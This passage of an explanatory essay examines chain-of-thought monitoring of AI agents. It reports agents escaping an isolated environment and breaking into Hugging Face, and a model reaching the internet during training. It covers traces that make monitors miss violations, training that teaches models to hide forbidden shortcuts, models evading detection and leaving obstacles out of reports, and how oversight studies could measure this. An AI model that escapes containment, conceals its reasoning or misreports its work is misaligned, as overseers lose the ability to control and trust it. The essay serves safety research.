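OpenAI has since moved to checking agents while they work. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes classifiers that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators read the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The system uses roughly 20% as much computation as the model activity it monitors. Four automated layers now come before the human response, according to OpenAI's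 *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

When the automated system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A person can read about 7,100 words, or 9,500 tokens, in that time if they don't stop to check anything, so a responder with a longer trace has to rely on the automated system to point out the relevant passages. The rule to pause when in doubt makes this less dangerous, because a responder who can't finish reading doesn't have to approve the activity.

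The system has had some success. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports on a replay of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. In a separate incident in September, a model reached the internet during training. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI ran the replay already knowing how the Hugging Face incident had unfolded, so a new kind of attack might be harder to catch. Neither case shows how much the traces contributed, because the system also inspects internal activity and tool use.

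### When a trace misleads the monitor

Reading the trace can also make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by AISI in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations in records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. It missed 19% of the records with violations when it had the actions without the full trace, and 51% when it had the full trace as well.

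The number of records behind these figures is unknown, and OpenAI's system card, its published safety report on the model, does not explain the result. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning may have made its actions seem justified, much as R1's traces made people in the exam-problem study more willing to accept answers. Exame gives only the missed violations, not the false alarms, so it is unclear whether the monitor became worse at telling violations from acceptable behaviour or only more reluctant to flag anything.

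AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process full traces only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. A developer could reduce the risk by running one monitor on the actions alone and another on the actions and trace, and flagging a record if either monitor detects a violation. In AISI's simulation, this approach would have caught at least 81% of the violations, though with more false alarms.

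The balance between a monitor's misses and false alarms determines how much people have to review. *Monitoring Monitorability* scores monitors by multiplying the share of bad cases they flag by the share of good cases they pass, so a monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. A monitor that flags 90% of bad cases and passes 99% of good ones scores 0.89. If one in 1,000 of the 54,000 tasks were bad, this monitor would catch about 49 of the 54 violations, leave the other five unreviewed, and raise about 540 false alarms. People would need about 62 hours to read the flagged traces at 2,000 tokens each, and only one in 12 of those traces would contain a real violation.

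### Why a reward for pleasing traces can backfire

Developers could try to close the gap between readers and models by rewarding traces that people like, but this could make traces look better without making them more truthful.

Suppose a developer trains a model by giving one point for a correct answer and 0.3 points for a trace that readers rate highly. On a hard question, the model can only guess, and it is right half the time. Attempts whose traces make the guess obvious earn 0.5 points on average. Attempts that present the guess as a neat derivation earn 0.8, because readers prefer them. Training makes the neat derivations more common, so readers lose a sign that they should be careful, although the model still guesses and is right half the time.

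The reward would work as intended only if readers could tell a real derivation from an invented one. The exam-problem study and the prover-verifier games suggest they often can't.

If a grader marks down traces in which the model mentions taking a forbidden shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by not taking the shortcut or by taking it without mentioning it. If the shortcut raises the chance of passing the task, the second option earns more reward. A developer would then see fewer suspicious traces and might conclude that the model had become more honest.

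OpenAI has a rule against grading traces directly when it trains reasoning models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Its guidelines include hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026).

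The rule is easy to break by accident. OpenAI found that graders had seen traces during some of the reinforcement learning for its recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assessed the company's evidence that this had not damaged monitorability and mostly agreed with its analysis. An outside review is useful because a model that had learned to write reassuring traces would look well behaved to anyone who relied on them.

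A developer who fine-tunes a model on traces that people have selected or tidied teaches it what readers like, even if graders never see its traces during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did something similar when its annotators filtered and corrected examples for R1. The guidelines don't address this kind of training because they cover only reinforcement learning.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose a reward that doesn't depend on a reader's approval. They reward a trace for being informative about the model's own output, using mutual information, which measures how much one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

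I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here Z is the trace, Y is the output and H is uncertainty in bits. If two outputs seem equally likely, the uncertainty is 1 bit. If reading the trace changes the odds to 90:10, the uncertainty falls to about 0.47 bits, so the trace provided about 0.53 bits of information about the output.

Bakker and Anwar tested the method on three models whose traces had become less monitorable, for example because of compression or training against a monitor, and monitorability improved in all three. But a trace can predict an output without giving the real reason for it. If a model picks option A because of a hint and then writes a long argument for A, the trace predicts the answer but leaves out the hint. The method may therefore be more useful for predicting harmful actions than for finding out what caused them.

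### Monitorability in current models

Most of the public evidence on current models comes from OpenAI's tests of its own systems, and it has become less encouraging. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning at the scale it was then using did not seem to meaningfully reduce monitorability. Three months later, it published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* (2026), which treated the models' poor control over their traces as reassuring for safety.

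By September, that reassurance had weakened. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its traces better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in them. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* (2026), the system card reports significantly lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths, so shorter traces can't be the only cause. When researchers instructed Astra to escape detection in adversarial tests, it sometimes succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra is better at this in some tests, according to the system card quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

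OpenAI also reports that Astra behaves more as its developers intend than Sol does. In the simulation of 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Astra may have committed fewer violations, or the monitors may have caught a smaller share of them. For example, if Sol committed 100 violations and monitors caught 80%, they would raise 80 flags. Forty flags for Astra could then mean 50 violations with the same detection rate, or 100 violations with a detection rate of 40%. The monitors probably catch many violations from the actions alone, so the effect of lower monitorability is likely to be smaller than in this example. To separate the two explanations, OpenAI would need to know how many violations its monitors miss.

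OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. Someone who sees only the final report and a summary of the model's reasoning would learn about an omitted obstacle only if the summary mentioned it.

OpenAI's researchers expect models to keep getting harder to monitor through their traces as they become more capable. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues base this conclusion on two indirect measures, which they call imperfect. They studied how well a model reasons without writing a trace and how well it can control what its trace contains. A model that doesn't need a trace can do more of its reasoning out of sight. Models that were better at predicting text before reasoning training also reasoned better without a trace, and so did models with certain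 architectures. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the trace.

OpenAI still describes preserving monitorability as a core goal. It now monitors all external use of Astra that involves tools, and its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) extends monitoring to most internal and external deployments. The company also says the Astra results show the need for audits that go beyond traces, some of which its outside assessors may provide. Apollo will test four claims, including that monitors could detect the reasoning behind any attempt to subvert safeguards. It will publish its conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, so readers may have to take some findings on trust.

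### What a sound test of human oversight would measure

OpenAI measures how well one model can read another model's trace. A test of human oversight would have to put people in the position of a user, an auditor or a responder, with the time and information each would actually have. The results could differ by role, since a summary might help a user reject a wrong answer but be useless to an auditor.

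For users, the main outcome would be the rates at which they accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Scored like the monitors, by the product of these two rates, people in the exam-problem study got about 0.28 with the answer alone, 0.35 with the raw trace and 0.36 with arguments for and against. A person who guesses can expect at most 0.25. A new kind of explanation should beat the study's scores, and researchers should report both rates as well as their product.

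Researchers would compare the decisions responders make from actions alone with those they make when they also see a summary, the raw trace or passages selected by a monitor. They would measure how long responders took and whether they found the passage that mattered. The test should include false alerts and violations the monitor missed, to show whether people can correct the monitor or merely follow it. AISI's result makes the comparison with actions alone essential, since a trace may contain a convincing excuse as well as useful information.

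For auditors, the main outcome would be how well they predict the model's behaviour when a hint, instruction or fact is missing. Comparing them with auditors who could also rerun the model would show how much of their success comes from reading the trace.

The cases should come from current models and, where possible, from real use. According to Exame, OpenAI found that six models voiced a suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real sessions with its coding tool. Traces from artificial tests may therefore differ from those overseers read at work.

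Such a study would need many traces because violations are rare. To distinguish an 80% detection rate from a 70% one by conventional statistical standards, researchers need about 290 violations in each group. If one trace in 1,000 contains a violation, that would take about 290,000 traces per group. Researchers would have to include a much higher share of violations and then calculate what the measured rates imply for ordinary traffic. People may look harder when they encounter a violation every few minutes than when they encounter one a month, so researchers would also need a smaller trial with realistic rates to check whether the results carry over.
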